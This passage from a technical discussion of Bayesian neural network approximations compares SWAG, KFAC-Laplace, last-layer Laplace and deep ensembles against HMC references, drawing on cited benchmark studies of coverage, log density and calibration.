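| KFAC-Laplace, linearised | Variance $1/\lambda$ | Lower confidence, mostly the same class | Inferred |
| Last-layer Laplace | Fixed near zero | Little, unless the pixels activate a feature that was always zero | Inferred |

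Izmailov and colleagues point out that SWAG builds its Gaussian from the path of an optimiser searching for the MAP solution. Weight decay keeps the untested weights near zero along that path, so the Gaussian gives them little variance. This lack of variance may leave SWAG overconfident on unfamiliar images, but here it protects the predictions from irrelevant pixels.

KFAC-Laplace does the opposite. Only the prior precision $\lambda$ limits the variance of the untested weights. With $\lambda = 25$, as in the earlier weight-decay example, 100 lit pixels would add noise with a standard deviation of 2 to each first-layer unit. Linearised prediction should limit the harm, because its mean logits are still those of the MAP network.

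The MAP network is robust only because weight decay pushes to zero any weights that the training data don't constrain. Izmailov and colleagues note that without weight decay, these weights would stay at their random starting values. A deep kernel's feature extractor should have the same weakness if it is trained without weight decay, because its random weights would distort the features passed to the Gaussian process.

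### How close do KFAC-Laplace and SWAG come to the reference?

Staber and Da Veiga (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian neural networks and evaluation metrics for regression tasks*, compared KFAC-Laplace, SWAG, deep ensembles and ten other methods with HMC. They used networks with 2,651 to 20,501 weights on four artificial regression problems, and generated 500 training sets for each problem. They measured coverage, the share of test values that fell inside a method's intervals, against a target of 95%.

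Deep ensembles matched HMC most closely in the distributions of both weights and predictions. On the first problem, where training and test inputs came from the same range, KFAC-Laplace's intervals were too wide, with 99% coverage, and SWAG's were far too narrow. For ensembles and SWAG, the table shows the coverage closest to 95% across ten learning rates.

| Test inputs | Deep ensemble | SWAG |
|---|---|---|
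| Same range as the training inputs | 95% | 20% |
| Include a gap in the training inputs | 96% | 27% |
| Include a gap with only two training points | 94% | 75% |
| Include two gaps and values beyond the data | 41% | 54% |

SWAG's intervals were narrow even on the first problem, where its mean prediction explained 99% of the variance in the test values. If those values included the noise in the data, it should account for about 4% of their variance, so they were probably noise-free. Coverage would then depend mainly on the model's uncertainty about the curve. On the third problem, SWAG reached 75% coverage, but its mean prediction explained only 54% of the variance.

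Ensembles look better in this table than they would in use, because choosing the learning rate by test coverage requires knowing the true test values. On the second problem, the ensemble with the most accurate mean prediction had only 74% coverage. On the fourth, no learning rate brought the ensemble's coverage even halfway to the target.

Closeness to HMC also did not guarantee good intervals. On the first problem, SWAG's predictions were among the closest to the HMC reference by maximum mean discrepancy, yet its best coverage was 20%. An ensemble that resembles HMC on familiar data can still behave differently on corrupted images, where resembling HMC would be a disadvantage.

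### Adding a posterior to every ensemble member

Fitting SWAG or Laplace around each member of an ensemble should bring the approximation closer to the true posterior. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested whether doing so also improves predictions. They trained 30 networks for each of five combinations of data and architecture, using images, film reviews and molecules. They fitted SWAG or last-layer Laplace to each network and formed ensembles of up to 20 networks. Their Laplace posterior used the full last-layer curvature or its diagonal, not Kronecker factors.

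The table shows results for unshifted CIFAR-100 images. A higher log predictive density is better.

| Networks | Log density, ordinary | Log density, SWAG | Log density, Laplace | ECE, ordinary | ECE, SWAG | ECE, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.022 | −0.960 | −0.997 | 0.066 | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| 2 | −0.885 | −0.863 | −0.884 | 0.019 | 0.037 | 0.032 |
| 5 | −0.799 | −0.802 | −0.813 | 0.034 | 0.063 | 0.064 |
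| 20 | −0.755 | −0.772 | −0.779 | 0.049 | 0.079 | 0.082 |

SWAG and Laplace both improved a single network, but with five or more networks the ordinary ensemble was better. Results were similar on most of the other data. On the molecule data, SWAG with 20 networks had a slightly higher log density than the ordinary ensemble of the same size (3.38 against 3.36). But an ensemble of SWA networks scored 3.42, so the gain came from moving the centre of each Gaussian.

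Underconfidence probably explains much of this. Averaging predictions raises accuracy, but it can't raise average confidence above that of the individual members. One SWAG posterior on CIFAR-100 had an accuracy of 74.4% and an ECE of 0.020, so its average confidence was at most 76.4%. Twenty of them together had an accuracy of 79.4%, at least three percentage points above their average confidence. Jordahn and colleagues had tuned each posterior to make its own network predict well. Differences between the networks added to the spread within each posterior, and the total was too large.

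Two further tests support this explanation. Using more than 200 samples brought no improvement, so sampling error was not the cause. Shrinking the covariances by a common factor improved the log density in nearly every case on the two CIFAR data sets. For SWAG on CIFAR-10, an intermediate width beat both the full posterior and the ordinary ensemble, so the variation around each solution contains useful information.

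The best width also depended on the method used to average predictions. For last-layer Laplace on a single CIFAR-10 network, a prior precision tuned for Monte Carlo averaging gave an ECE of 0.018. Switching to the probit approximation without retuning raised the ECE to 0.146, and retuning lowered it to 0.016. Tuning therefore partly corrects for errors in the averaging step, so the chosen width should not be read as an estimate of the true posterior's width.

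The combined methods also detected unfamiliar data better than ordinary ensembles, but with 10 or 20 networks the margin was very small and their predictions on familiar data were worse. No single method was the best detector on all the data sets.

### Why averaging across basins can still be right

Wilson and Izmailov argue for covering several basins because the Bayesian model average is an integral, which can be estimated well without faithful samples from the posterior. When the number of networks is limited, ones that make different predictions are more useful. Suppose three basins have equal posterior weight and their networks assign probabilities close to 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 to an image's true class. The exact average is about 0.6. One network from each basin gives about that value, while a hundred samples from the first basin give about 0.9. Wilson and Izmailov therefore treat deep ensembles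 as a form of approximate Bayesian inference rather than an alternative to it.

Results on CIFAR-100 agree with this part of the argument, since covering more basins helped more than describing one in detail. Jordahn and colleagues found that an ensemble of five ordinary networks had a much better log density than one SWAG posterior (−0.799 against −0.960). They also say that their results don't conflict with those of Wilson and Izmailov, who proposed improving ensembles by adding SWAG to each member. Adding SWAG helps when the ensemble has few networks, because it still misses much of the plausible variation. With 20 networks, the members already disagree enough, so the extra spread mainly lowers confidence that was not too high.

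The balance could differ under shift, where networks are more often overconfident and extra spread may help even in a large ensemble. Jordahn and colleagues tested detection of unfamiliar data but not calibration on corrupted images. The sleep-scoring results don't settle the question, because neither MultiSWAG nor the ordinary ensemble was clearly better on shifted recordings.
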